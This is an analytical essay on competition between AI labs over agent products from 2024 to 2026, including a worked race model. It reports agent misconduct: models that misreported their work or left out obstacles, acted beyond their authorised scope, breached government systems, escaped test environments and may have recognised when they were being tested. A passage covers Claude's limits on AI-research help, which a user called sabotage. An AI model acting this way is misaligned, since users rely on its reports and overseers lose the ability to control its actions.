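OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it was holding the model back. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help.

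Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", going ahead without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

These are serious faults in an agent that works unattended, because the user relies on the agent's own account of what it did overnight. If that account leaves out problems, the user will look in the wrong place for them.

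The faults also fit the worry that training models to complete tasks encourages them to overstep. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, quotes Jain describing the difficulty as finding "the right line between staying within scope, but also avoiding laziness". One model isn't enough to show that persistence caused the overstepping, but OpenAI evidently saw the two as connected, and it judged the more autonomous model unfit to sell.

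News reports disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it. Beaumont wrote "delaying", while Gangwar (2026) used "cancels" in the title *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* but thought a later launch was possible. Neither word appears in the quotes from OpenAI. Jain said only that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that the company had "chosen not to release" it, and Zeff reports that the company would concentrate on making future models safer.

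OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, names GPT-6 Astra as its predecessor. This strongly suggests that OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra but only delayed the upgrade, by between two and a half and seven weeks. OpenAI still used the 6.1 version number for another model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers. The tests listed in the addendum include whether Terra respects Auto-review and avoids deceiving users.

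GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's summary, which puts the new model roughly level with GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those involving agent work. But GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

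OpenAI seems to have removed most of the regression without fully fixing the honesty problem. An agent slightly misleads its user when it reports a finished job without mentioning a test it couldn't run, and such omissions are easy to miss. OpenAI's summary also compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra instead of the model it withheld, so it's hard to tell how much seven weeks of work achieved.

Mowshowitz is more pessimistic because the new model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. Its scores may therefore overstate how well it behaves, and similar results on the same tests could mean that OpenAI is losing ground. The concern is reasonable, but it would apply to any developer whose models can tell a test from a real job, so rivals' better scores would not be very reassuring.

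| Model | What the developer did | What customers got, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Gave it only to selected organisations, April 2026 | Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on 9 June |
| GPT-6 Astra | Slowed its release, 7 August | The model itself from 3 September, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Withheld it, 28 September | GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

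In each case, most customers waited no more than about two months for a comparable or better model. Developers in a race can evidently tolerate a delay of weeks, but none of these cases shows that they could tolerate one of a year.

Waiting was also easier for OpenAI in September than at most other times. GPT-6 Astra was only 25 days old, so the company still had a new flagship to sell, and it launched Dots on that model the next day. Waiting also spared OpenAI the political awkwardness of releasing a model known to exceed its instructions. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

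The decision may still have been sincere. OpenAI gave up a product announcement at its developer conference because its researchers objected, which is more than most companies have done publicly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for this but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. OpenAI could choose differently next time, perhaps when a rival has just overtaken it.

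### Incidents after release

Tests before release can't catch everything, so outsiders also need to know what agents do once they are running. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. Kobie lists several incidents that had emerged by late September, in which agents breached American government websites, including the Securities and Exchange Commission's, and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

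The incident most damaging to OpenAI's reputation was in Australia, where in June an agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI apologised for its response (Young, 2026, *OpenAI pulls GPT-6.1 Astra release after model falls short on safety*).

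In the roughly three months between the breach and the disclosure, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work and GPT-6 Astra, so customers had to decide whether to trust them without knowing about the breach. There is no public evidence that OpenAI delayed the disclosure to protect those launches.

A company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will appear more dangerous than one that does neither, so 19 cases do not prove that OpenAI's agents behave worse than others. Competition could seriously discourage disclosure, because rivals can use an honest company's reports against it. A count would be useful only if every developer reported the same kinds of incident and how many tasks its agents had carried out.

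Disclosure can also attract regulators. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since August the Commission has been able to restrict a general-purpose model's market access and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to The Next Web, some lawyers think the law exempts this kind of testing as research.

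If the Commission punishes only the companies that report incidents, others will learn to report less. Penalties for concealment would work better, since they would remove the advantage of staying silent. Regulators would then need a way to discover what a company hasn't told them.

### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outsiders see more of their work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

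About a month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay a publication.

The short gap, like two product launches in one week, suggests that one company was reacting to the other but does not prove it. OpenAI may have wanted to match Anthropic, or both may have been responding to the problems of that summer. If OpenAI was imitating Anthropic, the imitation was useful because it shows that companies can compete to look trustworthy as well as to sell autonomous agents.

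The arrangements address the lack of outside testing that the Index exposed. They also go further, because outsiders who test a finished product can't see what its developer left out. Someone inside the company could compare the test plan with the tests staff ran, and find out whether the plan changed after a rival's announcement. Whether the public learns of the findings would depend on the agreed scope and the company's redactions. A request to delay publication could also matter a lot, since a warning published a month after launch is of little use to people who have already connected the agent to their email.

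## Whether safety-focused labs speed up the race, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic's decision to let METR's assessors inside fits its reputation. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 out of concern about AI safety, and it has presented itself as the careful lab ever since. It has also often been early with agent products. It released computer use before any other large developer, and OpenAI and Cursor later changed their plans in response to Claude Code. Critics conclude that Anthropic speeds up the race it warns about. Its defenders reply that without Anthropic the race would be about as fast and more dangerous.

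### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Critics often accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise not to advance the frontier, meaning the best AI available. The nearest thing to a written promise is in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which says Anthropic doesn't publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress." It doesn't promise to keep Anthropic's own models behind its rivals'. It says Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began releasing it once public models had come closer to it in capability.

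Some people understood Anthropic to have promised more. A commenter in the online discussion *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying, roughly, that the company wanted to be near the front so that its research stayed relevant, but not at the very front, to avoid speeding up the race. Critics also say that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors the impression that it would release only second-best models. Someone who later joined the company remembers a vaguer position, that it would think carefully about when to release. These accounts are second-hand or from memory, so the safest conclusion is that Anthropic let people believe it would hold back but never put that in writing.

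By October 2024, Anthropic was clearly not limiting itself to second place. Claude's first score on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, was nearly double the 7.7% of the next-best model that worked from screenshots.

### Why it released computer use

Anthropic gave a safety argument for the launch:

1. Computer use mostly makes it easier for a model to apply skills it already has, so the main worries are present-day harms such as fraud and spam.
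2. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties the safeguards a model needs to how dangerous it is. The new Claude was still at AI Safety Level 2, which required nothing beyond the protections already in place.
3. Later models might reach Level 3 or 4 because they could contribute to a catastrophe, and computer use might make those risks worse.
4. It is therefore better to meet the problems of computer use on a weak model than to add the ability for the first time to a dangerous one.

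The company also gave a commercial reason, saying that computer use would open up a "huge range of applications". As a precaution before the American elections, which were two weeks away, it monitored election-related requests and steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and using government websites.

The argument for starting early has held up fairly well. Prompt injection turned out to be a serious problem, and hardly any attacks succeeded against Anthropic's models in the tests it commissioned in July 2026. Experience with real users probably helped, though Anthropic might have learned some of the same lessons from private testing.

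But this argument applied only for a short time. Seven months after the computer-use launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under Level 3 safeguards. By the time it gave Cowork control of users' screens in March 2026, it could no longer say that its models were too weak to be dangerous. Some people found the idea odd from the start. *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5* quotes the developer Ben Hylak, who joked that a company that had wanted to stop AI from destroying the world was now giving it "unfettered access to a computer".

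The argument also omits how other companies respond. An early launch gives everyone more time to find problems, but it shows competitors that the method works and gives them a reason to hurry. Whether an early launch helps overall depends on which effect is larger.

### A model of a race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

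A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". If e is 1, the team considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.8 and team B has 0.5, both know this, and e is 0.5.

1. A considers a safety level of 0.7, which would give it a score of 0.1. If B accepts defeat, the outcome is worth 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 to B.
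2. B could win instead by setting its own safety just below 0.4. This would be worth nearly 0.40 to B, so it would cut safety and win.
3. A therefore considers 0.6, for a score of 0.2. Accepting defeat is now worth 0.30 to B. To win, B would have to go just below 0.3, which is worth slightly less than 0.30, so B has no reason to do it.

The highest safety level A can sustain is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's highest sustainable safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, A could sustain only 0.3, and the risk would be 70%. With e at 0.3 or less, A could be completely safe.

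Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams can increase the danger. When everyone knows everyone's capability, this happens because the gap between the top two tends to shrink. They also found, to their surprise, that information can make things worse. A team that knows it is slightly behind also knows how much safety it has to give up to win. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and e is 1, the model gives these average risks:

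| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | 50% | 80% |
| Everyone knows every team's capability | 67% | 83% |

The paper gives every team the same enmity, but the question about Anthropic is what happens when a more careful lab joins. One way to represent such a lab is to give it an e of 0.1, so that it would be nearly as happy for a rival to succeed safely. Adding it to the race between A and B gives the following results:

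| Third team | Its capability | Its enmity | Most safety the winner can afford | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.6 | 40% |
| Ordinary lab, close second | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Careful lab, close second | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| Careful lab, slightly ahead | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| Careful lab, far ahead | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0% |

A careful lab does no harm here when it is in second place, because it won't cut safety to overtake A, but it doubles the risk when it has a narrow lead, because A will cut safety to overtake it. This supports the strategy the employee reportedly described, which was to stay near the front without leading. It also suggests that a careful lab that takes the lead should want a large one, which is hard to arrange when rivals are only months behind.

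The model fits agent products badly. In the model, the race ends when one developer finishes first, but OpenAI could go on selling Codex after Claude Code overtook it. The model also has a disaster hurting everyone equally, whereas a company whose agent empties a customer's bank account suffers more than its competitors. OpenAI apparently held Operator back for this sort of reason. Finally, safety work in the model only slows developers down, but Anthropic could sell longer unattended runs partly because it had built an automatic reviewer.

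The most important difference is that the model fixes each team's capabilities from the start, so no team can learn from another's launch or raise money because of it. The model can therefore show how a careful lab might make its rivals less careful, but not how it might speed them up, which is the main complaint about Anthropic. The model fits much better with a race to build self-improving AI, since the winner might not have to compete again.

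### Whether others would have shipped anyway

Anthropic's defenders argue that other companies would have released similar agents without it. The record mostly supports them.

| Anthropic's release | Similar product from a rival | Had the rival already started? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer use, October 2024 | Google's Project Mariner, 50 days later | Very likely, given the short gap |
| | OpenAI's Operator, 93 days later | Probably; by mid-November staff had a January date |
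| Claude Code, February 2025 | Codex CLI, 51 days later | Unclear; a good team could have built it in that time |
| | Cloud version of Codex, 81 days later | Probably; it needed a specially trained model |
| Cowork, January 2026 | ChatGPT Work, 178 days later | Partly; ChatGPT agent dated from July 2025 |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | Codex's Auto-review, about a month later | Unclear; both companies had the same problem |

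Computer use is the best example for those who argue that safety-focused labs do little to speed up the race. Anthropic may have led its rivals to launch some products weeks sooner, but it didn't give them the idea. Four months before Anthropic's release, Apple had already promised an assistant that could act across apps.

Claude Code is the critics' best example. Someone else would have built a command-line agent in 2025 if Anthropic hadn't, but it might not have been good enough to make Cursor declare a state of emergency or OpenAI move resources into Codex. These reactions came months after the launch, when Claude Code was already very successful. So Anthropic seems to have pushed its rivals more by selling a better product than by releasing one first.

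Another problem with this reasoning is that every lab can say the others would ship anyway, and if they all act on that belief, they help make it true. Anthropic replies that one company can't change this alone. Its chief executive and Google DeepMind's have both suggested that a company would need regulators' help to slow down, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

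In November 2026, the programmer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude models would "sabotage" machine-learning research. *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson denied weakening answers when users ask for help with AI research, but said the company had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Schirano had already set up software to send such work to OpenAI's Astra or Google's Neon. For this customer, Anthropic's caution changed which model did the work but didn't stop it. Such a limit could still slow AI research a little if the other models are worse at it or cost more.

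### What a place at the frontier buys

Anthropic's main reason for building leading models is that safety researchers need them. In *Core views*, it argued that some of the worst problems may appear only in models with nearly human abilities. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is debate, in which models argue opposite sides to help a person judge an answer. If careful researchers could study only models far behind the most advanced ones, their work might come too late.

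This is a good argument for being close to the frontier, but a much weaker one for advancing it. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind the best closed ones, so a researcher without a lab could study a fairly recent model in detail. Anthropic could correctly answer that new dangers appear in the newest models first, and that outsiders can examine those models only as far as the developer allows. But a company that always stayed three months behind would lose little of the research benefit. It would probably lose a lot of customers, which suggests that Anthropic is at the frontier more for revenue than for research.

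Revenue pays for the computing that the research needs, but it also creates pressure to keep growing. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views*, Matuschak objected that the company hadn't discussed anyone's incentives, although its founders, funders and staff would all have strong reasons to accelerate. That objection carries more weight now that Anthropic has gone public, raising more than $81 billion on 19 November 2026 at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Critics say the listing will test its commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success (McQue, 2026, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*).

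The best evidence that Anthropic also gained influence is probably a public letter from July 2026, in which employees of the leading labs asked for government help in developing tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. By 28 July it had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed. A small research group making the same request would have found it harder to get those names. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) took the letter as a sign that other labs increasingly shared Anthropic's main worry, that AI is advancing faster than anyone can safely control. The letter doesn't show that Anthropic changed anyone's mind, however, because researchers at OpenAI had seen the same models improve and could have developed the same worry on their own.

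### Whether good practice spreads

Finally, defenders argue that a careful company can raise standards elsewhere, because rivals copy its safety practices or lawmakers make them compulsory. A company can't drop a legally required practice just because a competitor has. The clearest example of such influence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

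Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit, because governments were also asking for these safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish them. But having a working example must have made the policies easier to ask for.

OpenAI may also have followed Anthropic's example in 2026 on outside assessors and phased releases. But OpenAI has sometimes been ahead of Anthropic, despite Anthropic's reputation for caution. OpenAI's Operator had built-in confirmations when Anthropic was still leaving them to developers. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with various outside testers.

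However, the same index gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, so Anthropic's example had done little to improve the companies that most needed it. Mistral objected in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises open-weight models, whose users are supposed to add their own controls. The grade may be unfair to Mistral, but the objection also means Mistral doesn't accept the standard Anthropic is trying to spread.

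Companies can also drop restrictions one after another. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. If rivals follow a careful lab when it tightens its rules, they may also feel freer to loosen theirs when that lab loosens its own.

### The pause commitment

This is why Anthropic's change to its policy in February 2026 mattered beyond the company. Anthropic had originally committed to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place first. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

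On 24 February, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the unilateral commitment. The new policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with outside review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic publicly explained the change. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new version was more flexible than binding the company in advance. In a statement to Business Insider, repeated by Firstpost, Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

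The evidence that competition influenced this decision is more direct than for any other decision in the competition over agents, because the people who made it publicly gave competition as a reason at the time, even though this embarrassed them. The commitment concerned training and releasing powerful models in general, not agents in particular, but those models make agents more capable.

Anthropic reasons that if the most careful lab stops and the others don't, the world gets powerful AI at nearly the same time from people who take fewer precautions. In the worked example, dropping out raises the risk from zero to 40% when the careful lab has a large lead, but halves the risk when the lead is narrow, which makes it the right choice in that case. Whether a pause would help therefore depends on how far ahead the lab is, and in February 2026 Anthropic's rivals were close behind.

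Critics reply that Anthropic already knew all this. Six months before making the commitment, Anthropic warned in *Core views* that rapid progress could set off competitive races and lead companies to release untrustworthy systems. A promise to pause is useful mainly when rivals are pressing ahead, because a company with no competition can pause whenever it likes. Anthropic may have expected regulation to arrive before the promise became hard to keep, and the regulation it got was weaker than it wanted. That makes the change more understandable, but Anthropic had still foreseen the risk.

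Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had concluded no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. This loss of trust may be the greatest harm, because a company that wants others to agree to slow down needs them to believe it would keep its side of the agreement.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a different criticism of the policy. She argues in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic had always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from existing AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. On this view, the pause commitment had never protected people from the most likely problems. Agents make this criticism more relevant, because an agent that deletes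 a database does real damage without coming near the policy's thresholds.

Within two months of dropping the commitment, Anthropic restricted Mythos, so it was still not willing to release everything it could build. In September it still described the policy as setting out when to slow development, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. But outsiders can no longer hold the company to a fixed rule, and have to trust its judgement each time.

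### "Not a safe AI company"

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

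More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and the Fields medallists Peter Scholze, James Maynard and David Mumford. Will Fithian, the statistician who criticised METR's time horizons, also signed. Holly Elmore, who runs a group that campaigns for a pause, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, rarely agree about AI, but both signed. A few signers have commercial interests in the field, among them Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

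The list shows how widely people distrust Anthropic. It says little about whether the company has made the race faster, since most signers have no special knowledge of that. The specific charges are more useful. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic*, reports three:

- Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
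- It weakened its scaling policy in February.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signers are largely right that Anthropic weakened the pledges in its policy, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", because the company announced the change on its website and explained it to the press. The charge about self-improving AI is the most serious, because it concerns the kind of race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which a narrow lead is dangerous and there may be no second chance. The lobbying charge bears directly on Anthropic's defence that it can't slow down without regulation. A company that says this should want strong regulation, so if Anthropic weakened safety bills to suit itself, one of its main reasons for staying in the race would look much less sincere.

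The signers say that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, but that Anthropic differs from them in claiming to be a safety company. They don't claim that it is worse than its competitors. Much of the defence could therefore be true even if the signers are right, because Anthropic could be safer than its rivals and still not be safe. The Future of Life Institute's index, which compares companies with one another, didn't give Anthropic a failing grade in July, yet the institute's founder, Max Tegmark, signed the statement in November.

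Anthropic had answered a similar accusation two months earlier. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction, and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about AI's benefits and risks. The company also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology.

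The reply covers how carefully Anthropic builds its models, but not whether it should be building them so quickly. Anthropic's position on speed is that everyone should slow down together. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the July letter, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon resigned. A company can consistently race while asking for a rule that would stop the race, just as a factory owner can support a pollution law without closing the factory first. But a company gives up very little by asking, and it may also benefit from the rule if it expects to be ahead when the rule takes effect.

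### Safe Superintelligence

One lab tried to stay out of the product race altogether. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said their first product would be a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that they would do nothing else until they had built it. The plan was meant to protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

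Investors valued Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion in April 2025, although it had no products. That is some evidence against the claim that a safety-focused lab needs products to raise money. But the company had raised only about $3 billion by then, far less than the leading labs were spending, so its example doesn't show that a lab can stay at the frontier without products.

Safe Superintelligence had released no agent for rivals to copy or overtake. It had published no safety practices for them to adopt, and there were no incidents to learn from because nobody outside the company was using its models. But it was still in the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe, since a company that goes straight for superintelligence is still trying to win. Its first contact with the public would come when its AI was most dangerous. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid that situation when it released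 computer use.

Sutskever later moved some way towards Anthropic's view. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he now thought it more important to release AI gradually and in advance, partly because people find it hard to imagine powerful AI until they see it. His company, Safe Superintelligence, still had no product to defend, so his change of mind is better evidence for early release than Anthropic's own account.
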